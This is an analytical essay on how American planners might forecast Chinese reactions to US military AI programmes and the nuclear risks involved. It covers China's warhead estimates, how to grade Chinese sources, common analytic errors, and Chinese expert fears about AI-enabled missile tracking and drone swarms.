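# Anticipating Chinese Responses to American AI Initiatives: Contingency Planning and Nuclear Risk

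## What planners try to forecast, and the terms they need

Contingency planning means deciding in advance what to do if a particular event occurs. American planners who deal with the People's Republic of China (PRC) prepare for events that others would bring about, such as a blockade of Taiwan, but they also have to prepare for the consequences of American actions, including the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and some uses of AI help to control such weapons while others help to find and destroy them. The Chinese government may react when the United States adopts a new military use of AI, so planners try to forecast what Beijing will say, what it will build or deploy, and what it will do differently in a crisis.

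Several American decisions depend on how China is likely to respond. Software that finds mobile missile launchers faster could help in a war over Taiwan, but if China responds by building more warheads or keeping more missiles ready to fire at short notice, the United States may end up in more danger than before. The forecast also affects smaller choices, such as whether to announce the system or keep it secret, whether to tell Beijing beforehand what the system cannot do, and how a commander should interpret a Chinese alert a week after deployment. Hui Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, concludes that the extent of China's nuclear expansion will depend heavily on the missile defences and the means of attacking nuclear forces that Washington chooses to build. If he is right, American decisions partly cause the expansion that American planners are trying to forecast.

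Planners can look for an answer in what Chinese experts write. Alex Lewis Richter, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for this approach in a 2025 article for *China Brief*, a Jamestown Foundation publication. He surveyed writing on AI and nuclear weapons by Chinese scholars and in the newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He concluded that knowing how the PRC conceives of AI in its nuclear strategy "allows planners to anticipate how the PRC may respond to U.S. technological initiatives."

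Richter heavily qualified this claim a paragraph later. He noted that Beijing has talked for years about what AI can do for armed forces and economies, but has disclosed little about its nuclear build-up or operational concepts, let alone any plan to put AI into nuclear weapons systems. Analysis of this kind therefore has "limited predictive power". The remaining claim, that the experts' views could influence later policy, is much weaker than a claim to anticipate a response.

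In at least one important case, an American who treated Chinese experts' writings as a forecast would have missed a nuclear build-up. Tong Zhao (2024) points out in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that shortly before foreign researchers revealed China's large new fields of missile silos, senior Chinese experts, including leading military experts, were still arguing that the country's nuclear deterrent remained largely credible and needed only modest upgrades.

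### The vocabulary of nuclear strategy

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. For example, a missile submarine hidden at sea can still retaliate after an enemy has destroyed the silos on land.

Counterforce attacks aim to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. They can be nuclear or conventional, so a salvo of conventional missiles against China's silo fields would be counterforce.

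Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a country warns and orders its nuclear forces. China publishes little about its own NC3. According to research for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American body, a nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military authority, to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that runs a conventional campaign. Lora Saalman cites this research in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026).

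No first use, China's declared policy since 1964, is a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Taken literally, it rules out a nuclear strike even to avert defeat in a conventional war over Taiwan. Beijing repeated the pledge in a white paper on arms control in November 2025.

Launch on warning means firing a retaliatory strike after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. The Pentagon believes that China is building this option, called "early warning counterstrike". The Pentagon's December 2025 report, as cited by Erickson (2025), describes detection of an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and an alert in three to four minutes. Launch on warning is compatible in principle with a policy of no first use, because the other side has already fired. But if the warning is false, the country that launches in response becomes the first to use nuclear weapons.

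Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or networks, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. The usual example is China's DF-26, a missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres that can carry either kind of warhead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counts 300 launchers and assumes that roughly a third have a nuclear mission. American aircraft that bombed a DF-26 base to protect ships in a conventional war might unintentionally destroy nuclear weapons, and Chinese commanders would have to guess whether the United States had meant to.

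### Two meanings of strategic stability

Arms-control specialists usually use "strategic stability" in a narrow sense, to mean a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race in arms. It includes crisis stability, which concerns the pressure to use nuclear weapons first during a crisis, and arms-race stability, which concerns the pressure to build more or different weapons in response to a rival. A new sensor could weaken arms-race stability without affecting crisis stability, for instance if China responded by building another hundred missiles but neither side felt more pressure to fire early.

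Chinese writers do not all use the term this way. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, Li Bin, a Chinese technical expert on arms control, describes two schools, which he calls reductionist and holistic. The reductionists, among whom he counts himself and military scholars such as Lu Yin, use the narrow meaning. The holistic school, in which he places Men Honghua of Tongji University, understands strategic stability as comprehensive stability among nations, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many.

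According to Li, the holistic view is widely influential among international relations academics and foreign policy practitioners. The reductionists have a narrower academic following, but they research nuclear strategy and take part in nuclear dialogues, including Track 2 dialogues, which are talks between experts outside government whose results often reach officials. An American who learns about Chinese thinking at such meetings is therefore likely to hear the reductionists' narrow meaning more often than its standing in Beijing justifies.

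Zhao goes further than Li, writing that many Chinese nuclear experts have largely accepted the term's Western meaning but China's political leaders never have. The leaders use it for the overall state of a relationship between two countries. With the United States, they mean above all that Washington should accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist with it peacefully and respect what Beijing calls its core interests. Zhao found the term so confusing that he replaced it with "political stability" for the leaders' meaning and "nuclear stability" for the narrow one, which covers both crisis stability and arms-race stability.

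The official description of the relationship now uses the broad meaning of "strategic stability". In Beijing in May 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), gives Xi's definition: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and a peace that both sides can expect to last. The definition does not mention nuclear weapons. Taiwan came up in the talks as the most important issue between the two countries. The leaders reaffirmed the formula in Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). According to China Policy's summary of his argument, Shen Yi of Fudan University holds that the new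 phrase deliberately extends the old concept from nuclear war, arms races and crisis escalation to politics, economics, technology and global governance.

American readers disagree about how much this matters. Rust (2026), in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, thinks agreement on the broad meaning of strategic stability could help prepare for talks about the narrow one, which concerns nuclear forces. Nye, in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, reads Beijing's broad usage as a demand that Washington keep out of China's affairs, and as a way to assign blame later, since Beijing can present any new tariff, export control or arms sale to Taiwan as an American breach. Whether or not Nye is right about the motive, Chinese officials could condemn an American AI programme as a threat to strategic stability when it has no effect on either side's nuclear forces,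 and planners could not tell from the complaint alone which meaning the officials intended.

### The size of China's nuclear force

Current estimates put China's stockpile at about 620 warheads, up from some 290 in 2019. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives about 600 for January 2025 and about 620 for January 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives a headline figure of "approximately 600". The detailed table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains the difference, listing 601 warheads for operational forces and 19 more for launchers not yet in service. Largely the same researchers produced all these figures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

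The Pentagon's separate estimate, published in December 2025, put the stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024", according to Breaking Defense (2025). That count is slightly higher and for an earlier date, although War on the Rocks cautions that many of the report's data points stop in late 2024 or early 2025. None of these differences is large enough to change a plan.

The projection for 2030 is much less certain. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by then. To grow from 620 at the start of 2026 to 1,000 at the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 a year. SIPRI's two latest estimates differ by only 20, and the Pentagon itself reported that production was slower in 2024 than in previous years. But China has room to speed up. The Bulletin's table lists 320 silo launchers for the DF-31B missile but only 150 warheads for them, which the Bulletin estimates is about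 half the eventual number. Beyond that, the total depends on how many more silos China builds and fills, how many warheads each missile carries, and how many submarines it puts to sea. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have far fewer than the United States, which has about 3,700, or Russia, which has about 4,300.

### Three kinds of American initiative

"AI" covers too many things for a single forecast. A planner has to begin by asking where the United States would put it.

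Most people first picture AI inside NC3, where software might screen early-warning data, predict equipment failures, or offer commanders a list of options. Much of this is decision support, in which software sorts information or proposes options and a person decides. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control that decision. Richter observes that such a promise leaves AI's role in NC3 largely open, because there are many ways to add AI while keeping people in the process. Kristensen and Korda report that AI in the nuclear-armed states' NC3 is generally assumed to serve mainly maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, not targeting or launch authority. Secrecy makes this hard for outsiders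 to check, including Chinese analysts studying American systems.

AI in conventional sensing, strike and missile defence may bear more directly on China's second-strike capability, even though it involves no nuclear weapon. Examples are image analysis that picks out mobile launchers, groups of drones that search an area together, and software that helps an interceptor tell a warhead from a decoy. Saalman's survey of systems that the United States could deploy alongside nuclear platforms includes the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a combat drone that AI can pilot. She also notes that the United States refers to "human control" over nuclear decisions but only to "human judgement" over conventional force, a distinction that is hard to apply to an aircraft or missile with both nuclear and conventional roles.

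General-purpose frontier models, the most capable systems that companies such as OpenAI build for all customers, are the hardest to categorize. The American national laboratories, some of which design and maintain nuclear warheads, use OpenAI's models, according to Saalman. Such a model can draft a maintenance schedule or look for flaws in an adversary's software, and the contract need not specify which, so Chinese analysts may have to judge the model by what it could do if the military used it. Companies also release new versions for commercial reasons, so planners do not always have a clear deployment date from which to start watching for a reaction.

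### Three kinds of Chinese response

The responses need separating as well, chiefly because they run on different clocks.

Statements are the quickest and easiest response. When the Trump administration announced Golden Dome, a planned missile defence of the American homeland, Chinese scholars criticised it as a blow to strategic stability. Li Bin cites Guo Xiaobing's observation that Washington had for the first time publicly aimed such a system at peer or near-peer competitors. This category also includes official silence and denial. Zhao recounts that after the silo fields were discovered, the government declined to comment, state media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later denied any significant expansion. Changes in official wording can be subtler. In 2024 China affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its November 2025 white paper returned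 to the vaguer "relevant weapon systems". Saalman takes this as a sign that the Chinese position is ambiguous and open to change, and the evidence supports little more than that.

Long-term programmes are easy to attribute to the wrong cause because years can pass between a decision and its visible results. Zhang dates the decision on the scale of the new nuclear force to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16, but construction of the roughly 320 new silos began only in 2020. If Zhang is right, an analyst who looked for an American provocation in the year before construction began would have looked about four years too late. Similarly, a Chinese programme that appears soon after an American AI announcement may already have been under way, and a real response to the announcement may not be visible until the 2030s.

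In a crisis, China could respond within hours by dispersing its mobile launchers, sending submarines to sea, fitting warheads to missiles or preparing to launch on warning. Some of these steps could serve as indicators, observable events that planners choose in advance because they make one forecast more likely than another. Warhead movements may be ambiguous indicators. China is thought to store the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, so moving them could mean that it is preparing for war. But Kristensen and Korda cite Pentagon assessments that a few mobile battalions may now carry warheads during peacetime exercises, so the movement could also mean that crews are training.

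## Finding and weighing Chinese sources

American planners depend largely on what Chinese leaders, officers and scholars write to understand China's reasons for acting, because a satellite image can show trucks leaving a warhead depot but not why they left. According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), Chinese strategists and defence academics have published thousands of commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles that bear on AI in war, most of them in Chinese. Many of the journal articles are in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database. The European Leadership Network (2023) has compiled a bibliography on AI and nuclear command. Finding texts is therefore easier than deciding how much any one of them should change a forecast.

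### Ranking texts by their distance from decisions

To judge how close a text is to China's decision-makers, a reader should first establish who employs the author, where the text appeared, who was supposed to read it, and what the author hoped to achieve. In *Deciphering China's Intentions* (The Asan Forum, 2019), Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University separates authoritative sources, such as Party documents and senior officials' speeches, from non-authoritative ones, such as books and articles by academics and think-tank experts. He credits Michael Swaine with identifying a quasi-authoritative class in between, which includes certain editorials in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. Chinese sources on AI and nuclear weapons rank roughly as follows.

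| Source | Distance from decisions | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches by Xi, Party congress reports | Closest | Priorities and official vocabulary | Technical plans |
| Government white papers | Close, but partly for foreign readers | The declared position | The size and readiness of forces |
| Texts from the PLA's National Defense University and Academy of Military Science | Inside the bodies that teach officers and develop concepts | Ideas that senior officers learn or debate | Whether leaders have adopted an idea |
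| Theory articles in the PLA Daily | Official newspaper, individual authors | Ideas that editors let officers read | Orders and war plans |
| Defence-engineering journals | Far from policy, near the hardware | Technical obstacles | Nuclear policy |
| Civilian scholars | Usually furthest, though a few advise officials | The range of argument | Secret capabilities |

Procurement records do not fit into this order, because they are traces of decisions that someone has already made.

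Even a high-ranking Chinese source can be wrong or misleading. In November 2025 the government repeated in a white paper that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires. Liang (2026) sets that statement beside an American intelligence assessment that China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. The white paper is excellent evidence of the position Beijing wants to present, but it offers little evidence of how many missiles China will deploy. Wuthnow gives a clearer example, in which Xi pledged in 2015 not to militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea and satellite images soon showed that China was militarizing them.

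Authoritative texts can also be too vague to use. In 2017 Xi set the goal of "world-class forces" by mid-century. Wuthnow lists several things this might mean, from modern equipment to the ability to win a regional war against the United States, and doubts that senior officials have settled on one. Less authoritative writing can help, since scholars who know officials sometimes explain what a slogan is supposed to mean. But Wuthnow warns that foreigners find it hard to tell well-informed experts from those who merely publish a lot.

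The military texts differ in how well they represent institutional views. The PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* (2020) is a textbook that senior officers study, so its chapter on strategic deterrence shows what the institution thinks they ought to know. A journal article by researchers at the Academy of Military Science is weaker evidence of institutional views, even though the PLA has told the academy to combine new technology with operational concepts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, quotes two of the academy's researchers, whose work surfaced in a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. They wrote that AI could let the United States cut nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The passage is worth reading as a sign of Chinese concern because of where they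 work, but the 90-second figure needs separate evidence because their position gives them no special knowledge of American command systems.

A single article on military theory in the PLA Daily is better read as a contribution to a debate that the editors permit than as a statement of policy. Readers often treat anything in the paper as policy because it is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read all of the paper's roughly 370 articles on military theory from 2023 and found 132 that dealt with "intelligentization", the PLA's word for applying AI to warfare. Some writers predicted that AI would dominate battlefield decisions, while others held that humans would remain supreme for the foreseeable future, and the commission cannot have adopted both positions.

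Contract notices are less likely to be propaganda because they are dull. The Council on Geostrategy (2022), a British think tank, describes how researchers used building tenders and recruitment advertisements, along with satellite images and leaks, to expose the camps in Xinjiang that the Party had tried to hide. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has applied the method to military AI. CSET researchers examined nearly 350 contracts from 2020, and a later CSET report draws on 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. These totals can't show how much purchases grew, because the later report covers twice as many years and the two counts used different records. Public notices also omit purchases that the PLA keeps secret, which are likely to include those most closely related to nuclear weapons.

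### Two surveys and what came after them

It is hard to tell from a single article whether its author is typical. Two surveys were meant to address this by covering many articles. Their coverage ends in 2020 and 2022, before most of the work on large language models, so both are now historical evidence.

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* covers 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. The researchers used the same framework to record what each author argued about AI's effects on military capability and strategic stability. They chose journals because high-level plans are poor guides to what engineers are building, and because sceptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk".

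The Chinese writers in the sample expected AI to improve detection, targeting and strikes, and thought it would undermine strategic stability. They most often argued that it could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate. They worried about specific American technology, including the AGM-158C anti-ship missile and software that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks. Compared with public reporting, they also tended to overrate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or mistaken projections. CSET compares this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles. This is perhaps the survey's most useful finding for a forecaster, because China may respond to capabilities that its experts wrongly attribute to an American system. A planner who knows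 the system's real limits would then underestimate the response.

The other survey, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), appeared in *International Affairs*, and Lancaster University hosts a copy. It covers every article in CNKI whose title contained the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military". The search found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 characters. The survey combines a reading of these articles with a software count of how often each word appeared. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and its name appeared more often than those of all other countries combined.

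Chinese authors wrote little on the subject until 2015, then a great deal. The growth followed the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, an American plan to keep a military lead through new technology, and the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program over a champion of the board game Go. The most cited article in the sample discusses AlphaGo's military potential, and one of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng, taught at the PLA's National Defense University. In 2016 the White House published two papers on AI, and in 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan that some foreign analysts thought closely resembled them. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* concludes that Chinese strategists see the United States as a benchmark, a source of anxiety and a model to copy.

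That conclusion holds for the writing but is harder to extend to the government's choices. A word count measures attention, and authors may mention the United States because its armed forces publish more than others. According to a footnote in the study, some Chinese AI initiatives also date from before 2016, so the American papers cannot have prompted all of them.

Bresnick extended the CSET work with 130 CNKI articles from 2020 to 2022, and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Of those 59, authors linked to the PLA wrote 20, defence-industry researchers 16 and academics outside the PLA 12. Many doubted that China could collect good military data, secure its networks or test its systems properly, and many distrusted AI in combat. By contrast, the Lancaster-hosted study reports that caution was rare, and names Li Hao and Du Yanbo as exceptions for warning that hasty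 adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

The two samples come from the same database and overlap in time, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how each scholar chose and read the articles. Bresnick concentrated on articles about obstacles, which naturally express worries. A search for titles that join "intelligent" to "military" tends to find enthusiastic authors, as the Lancaster-hosted study partly acknowledges. An author can also want AI urgently while distrusting it. Takagi found both attitudes in the PLA Daily in 2023, where some articles listed the dangers of biased data, runaway weapons and unintended escalation, while others expected AI to bring new forms of war.

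Research from 2026 confirms parts of this picture but does not settle how typical it is. *China and AI-Military Integration*, a policy brief from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, describes analysts who still see AI as a chance to "overtake on a curve", the phrase Chinese officers used in the period Bresnick studied. Saalman compares China with India and the United States, and looks at nuclear systems as well as expert opinion. Neither removes the basic limit of the surveys, which is that they cover only what people with permission to publish chose to publish.

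### How readers go wrong

Chinese authors often get their facts about AI from Western ones. *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu 2021), a Tsinghua University report on the dangers of military AI, opens with the claim that the armed forces of six countries, including China, are increasing their investment in AI research. Zhu's source is a report by three Western researchers, Frank Slijper, Alice Beck and Daan Kayser. An American who cited Zhu as Chinese confirmation of a Chinese build-up would really be citing Western research. Analysts can avoid this mistake by following the footnotes to the original evidence. Repeated figures, identical lists of American programmes and shared jargon are warning signs that a claim is borrowed. A borrowed claim still shows which American texts Chinese readers take seriously, but it should count once however many authors repeat it.

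Chinese authors who warn of an American threat may also be asking for money. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which makes defence electronics, wrote in 2017 that the United States was trying to widen its lead and that China urgently needed to develop military AI. Wuthnow suspects similar motives in the armed services, where competition for funds may have encouraged the navy to stress long-range missions and the army to stress its role in a Taiwan campaign. Readers can check for this by comparing the author's employer and the funding note with the article's recommendations. If the article calls for more of whatever the author's institute produces, its account of the threat deserves less weight. It shouldn't be dismissed, because the author may still be right and a successful appeal for funds produces real weapons.

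Missing texts are harder to notice than slanted ones. Bresnick warns that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove entire publications, which would distort any survey. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he treated recommendations for improvement as indirect admissions of weakness. That is sensible, but it can overcorrect, since some recommendations don't imply a weakness. Wuthnow warned in 2019 that foreigners could also lose access to Chinese databases, periodicals and even contacts as relations worsened. If articles on a subject become scarcer, censors may have removed them, a database may have closed to foreigners, or Chinese scholars may have lost interest, and a simple count cannot distinguish these. Dated copies help with deletions. Bresnick worked from a snapshot of CNKI taken on 30 March 2023, so later removals could not alter his sample.

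Translation errors appear even in careful published work. Takagi writes that Xi mentioned intelligentization three times at the 2022 Party congress and that the concept was absent in 2017. Bresnick writes that Xi called for faster intelligentization in his 2017 speech. The Chinese text of that speech supports Bresnick, as it includes the phrase 军事智能化 ("military intelligentization"). A search for "intelligentization" in an English version could easily miss it. Dating the idea to 2022 would make it look like a reaction to events that it preceded. At a minimum, analysts should check the Chinese wherever an argument depends on one word or on a word's absence.

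Mirror-imaging means assuming that the other side reasons as one's own side would. American officers value mission command, in which a senior officer sets the aim and juniors decide how to achieve it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found PLA researchers recommending the same practice as a way to cope with faster wars and floods of data. An American who assumes that the PLA will adopt it because it is efficient may overlook that Party leaders also care about control. *Beyond China's Black Box* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, describes a leadership that wants better coordination but will not let government bodies coordinate with one another if that might weaken the centre. Those leaders might buy AI to supervise junior officers more closely. Analysts can check for mirror-imaging by writing out each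 step of a forecast and marking those with no Chinese evidence behind them, which usually include the assumption that the PLA will do something because it works better.

Finally, alarming passages are more likely to reach an American briefing than dull ones. *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (Jia and Wang, 2020) argues that AI strengthens great powers' conventional deterrence without affecting strategic stability based on nuclear deterrence. Jia taught at China Foreign Affairs University and Wang at Peking University, so neither spoke for the PLA, but neither do many of the frightened authors whom Americans quote. Someone who searches for "AI" and "nuclear threat" will not find their paper. Researchers can make such selection visible by fixing the search terms and dates in advance, then reporting how many texts disagreed. Bresnick told Lawfare, an American national security publication, that he began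 his survey after hearing two claims about China's military AI that he thought lacked evidence.

### Would Beijing gain by exaggerating its fears?

If American officials hold back a weapon because Chinese experts say it frightens them, Beijing has a reason to sound frightened. An alarmed government and a calm one would then publish the same warnings, and Washington couldn't use them to tell whether Beijing was alarmed. On this view, Washington should ignore them.

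The deception argument holds only if Chinese authors are writing for Americans, but most of the evidence in the surveys comes from specialist articles in Chinese. Bresnick thinks it unlikely that their authors deliberately misrepresent technology, because their main readers are other Chinese defence experts. The authors also disagree with one another, as Jia and Wang show, which would be odd in a deception campaign. Chinese readers usually take American strength as a reason for China to spend more, so an author who wants a larger budget may well exaggerate, but to persuade officials in Beijing rather than to mislead Americans.

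A Chinese official who sounds frightened in the hope of scaring Washington into restraint might instead persuade it to press its advantage. After reading Chinese engineers' complaints about scarce data, undertrained personnel and a lack of advanced chips, CSET recommended that Washington restrict the PLA's access to all of these. A Chinese admission that American sensors could find mobile missile launchers might similarly encourage the Pentagon to buy more sensors.

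The suspicion is much more reasonable for statements aimed at foreigners. Wuthnow notes that Chinese officials at regional security conferences often portray the United States as the provocateur, partly to divide it from its allies. White papers, interviews with Western newspapers and remarks at Track 2 dialogues also have foreign audiences. A planner can compare them with what the same institutions publish in Chinese. A fear that also appears in technical journals and leads China to harden bases or buy decoys is more credible than one that officials express only in English.

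Even if Chinese fears are sincere, that would not prove that American restraint works. CSET recommended weighing the drawbacks of particular systems, such as software to track China's mobile launchers, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether China would hold back in return. Chinese experts often cite the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up, but they might find other reasons if the gap closed. The exaggeration argument therefore justifies discounting some sources, but planners need evidence of how China has behaved to judge whether it would reciprocate restraint.

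### Why expert opinion may never reach the decision

An expert can be honest and well informed but still irrelevant. *Understanding China's National Security Decisionmaking*, a RAND primer for American officials (Burdette, Mei and colleagues, 2026), divides government decisions into information, analysis and authorities. For China, this means asking what the leaders are likely to know, how they will interpret it and who has authority over which decisions. The primer opens with the October 2020 scare, in which Chinese officials feared an American attack that nobody in Washington was planning. Predicting their alarm required knowing what information had reached them and how they understood it, rather than knowing more about American intentions.

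An engineer in Beijing might conclude that a new American image-analysis program cannot find missile launchers hidden in tunnels. His finding could restrain China's reaction only if his superiors passed it upward and China's leaders believed it before they committed themselves to a response. A superior who wants funds for new launchers may leave it out of his report, and an adviser may consider it complacent. An American who finds the engineer's article in a database therefore can't assume that China's leaders know about the finding.

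The silo fields show why these distinctions matter. The experts who called for only modest upgrades may have lacked information, or leaders may have heard their analysis and rejected it. If Zhang's dating of the decision is right, some of the advice came years too late to affect it. Analysts can't tell from the articles alone which explanation is right, and each requires a different correction to the next forecast.

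Xi's concentration of power makes it harder to trace how experts' views reach him. CNAS suggests that it has raised the risk of groupthink among the loyalists around him and left more officials carrying out policy instead of making it. It classes the flow of information to senior leaders as a "known unknown". Chinese nuclear scientists and engineers have argued for restraint in the past, but according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, it is now uncertain how far they can influence decisions. CNAS's *Assessing China’s Nuclear Decision-Making* (2025) concludes that Xi probably sees nuclear weapons as a source of prestige and as increasingly relevant, but that his beliefs about what they can achieve are less clear.

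Experts do sometimes matter. Wuthnow points to 1999, when an American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and a debate in Chinese policy circles led to an official judgement about the threat from the United States. Outsiders may learn more from a debate when leaders have not made up their minds. Even then, they need more than a list of participants, because an adviser's influence depends partly on who else is in the room and whether anyone dares to disagree. Jost (2025), in *Chinese Foreign Policy Decisionmaking*, complains that much scholarship overlooks how the interaction between decision-makers shapes what China does.

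### Grading one PLA Daily article

On 20 July 2021 the PLA Daily ran an opinion article about military AI that entered the American debate through Richter. He describes it as warning that drone swarms could penetrate layered air defences and strike first at China's means of nuclear retaliation, giving the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". A briefing slide could summarise an article like this as "China fears American drone swarms".

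An analyst would first establish what the article contains. Richter's footnote to the passage cites a different text, a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in the academic journal *Foreign Affairs Review*. The English paragraph therefore draws on two texts with different dates and readers. The analyst has to read both and match each claim to its source before grading either text.

The outlet gives the article moderate standing. The Central Military Commission's newspaper would be unlikely to print an idea that its editors thought unacceptable. But an opinion article ranks well below a speech by Xi or a white paper, and the next day's issue shows why. It carried an essay on drone warfare that described the tools for defending against drones as relatively rich, citing Armenia's use of mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles against Azerbaijan's drones in Nagorno-Karabakh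 (PLA Daily, 2021). That essay was about ordinary battlefields, so it does not contradict the warning about nuclear forces, but it makes it hard to treat the earlier article as the newspaper's settled view of drones.

The article was in Chinese and its most likely readers were officers, so it was probably not meant to manipulate Washington. An attempt to win funds is more plausible, and the analyst should find out whether the author worked for a body that develops air defences. The analyst should also check whether the argument draws on American sources, because the phrase "unilaterally assured destruction" plays on the American term "mutual assured destruction".

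As Richter summarises it, the claim is about what swarms could do, with no test or named American system to support it. He also reports the opposite view, from a 2020 article in Peking University's *Journal of International Studies*, that drones with conventional explosives are not effective against reinforced silos and have less range than ballistic missiles. Chinese behaviour so far provides little evidence either way. Construction of the new silos began in 2020, so an article from July 2021 cannot explain them. Contract notices for counter-drone equipment at missile bases would be better evidence that someone with control over spending shared the fear.

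The article is evidence that, in mid-2021, the idea that drone swarms might threaten China's nuclear retaliation was acceptable enough for officers to read in their official newspaper. That is reason enough to include this fear among the possible Chinese reactions to an American swarm programme. The article does not show that Xi or the Central Military Commission held the fear, that American drones could do what it describes, or how China would respond if they could. As of December 2026, it is also more than five years old.

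An article like this should change a forecast only slightly, because it would probably have appeared whether or not China's leaders were worried. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a planner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China's leaders seriously fear drone swarms. Suppose also that the article had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if they did and a 70 per cent chance if they did not, because a newspaper that prints hundreds of theory articles a year will cover most new weapons eventually. The probability then rises to 0.45 divided by 0.80, or about 56 per cent. Ten more articles that repeated the same American source would barely raise it further.

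## What Chinese experts say about AI and nuclear weapons

Chinese writers describe five American uses of AI as threats to China's nuclear forces: software that finds and tracks missiles, faster decision-making, cyberattacks on nuclear networks, drone swarms, and underwater vehicles that follow submarines. Others doubt some of these threats. Many Chinese writers also want China's own forces to use AI, especially to help judge whether a warning of attack is real.

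Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of The New York Times, reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies in an article published on 23 November 2026. According to Stanciuc, Buckley found military researchers worried that American AI would make China's nuclear missiles easier to find and destroy. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst of Chinese nuclear strategy, told Buckley that Beijing thinks AI is making it much harder for its missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote to the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security said that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

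The review is good evidence that the fear exists, but weaker evidence of anything else. Noude (2026) points out in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* that the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Brown and Stokes are Americans interpreting Chinese views, and Sun was writing to an American newspaper, so the Chinese studies matter more than the three comments.

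### Finding and tracking missiles

A mobile missile launcher survives mainly because an attacker does not know where it is. Chinese authors fear that AI will search satellite images and radio signals much faster than human analysts can, then combine the results to locate a launcher in time to strike it.

Ding Yi (Shanghai University of Political Science and Law) and Jiang Tianjiao (Fudan University) set out this argument in detail in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), a journal article on American military AI and strategic stability. Citing a 2015 article by two American scholars, they write that American stealth drones can secretly drop sensors, and that software then turns the sensor data into a constantly updated picture of launcher sites and patrol routes. They also cite a University of Missouri team that trained a program to spot suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images, which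 is a different task from tracking a mobile nuclear launcher.

Ding and Jiang think missile defence makes the problem worse. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency is applying machine learning to tracking and to telling real targets from false ones. In a hypothetical example, if 50 Chinese missiles survived an American first strike and American interceptors could stop ten, 40 would get through. If better tracking cut the survivors to 15, the same interceptors would leave only five. The United States would then have a stronger incentive to strike first, which would weaken crisis stability.

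A 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy suggests that even a partial American capability would alarm Beijing. They argued that AI could do harm by making Chinese retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remained possible. According to Saalman's summary of the report, they also expected leaders on the weaker side to feel more pressure to launch first, or to build more dangerous weapons to compensate.

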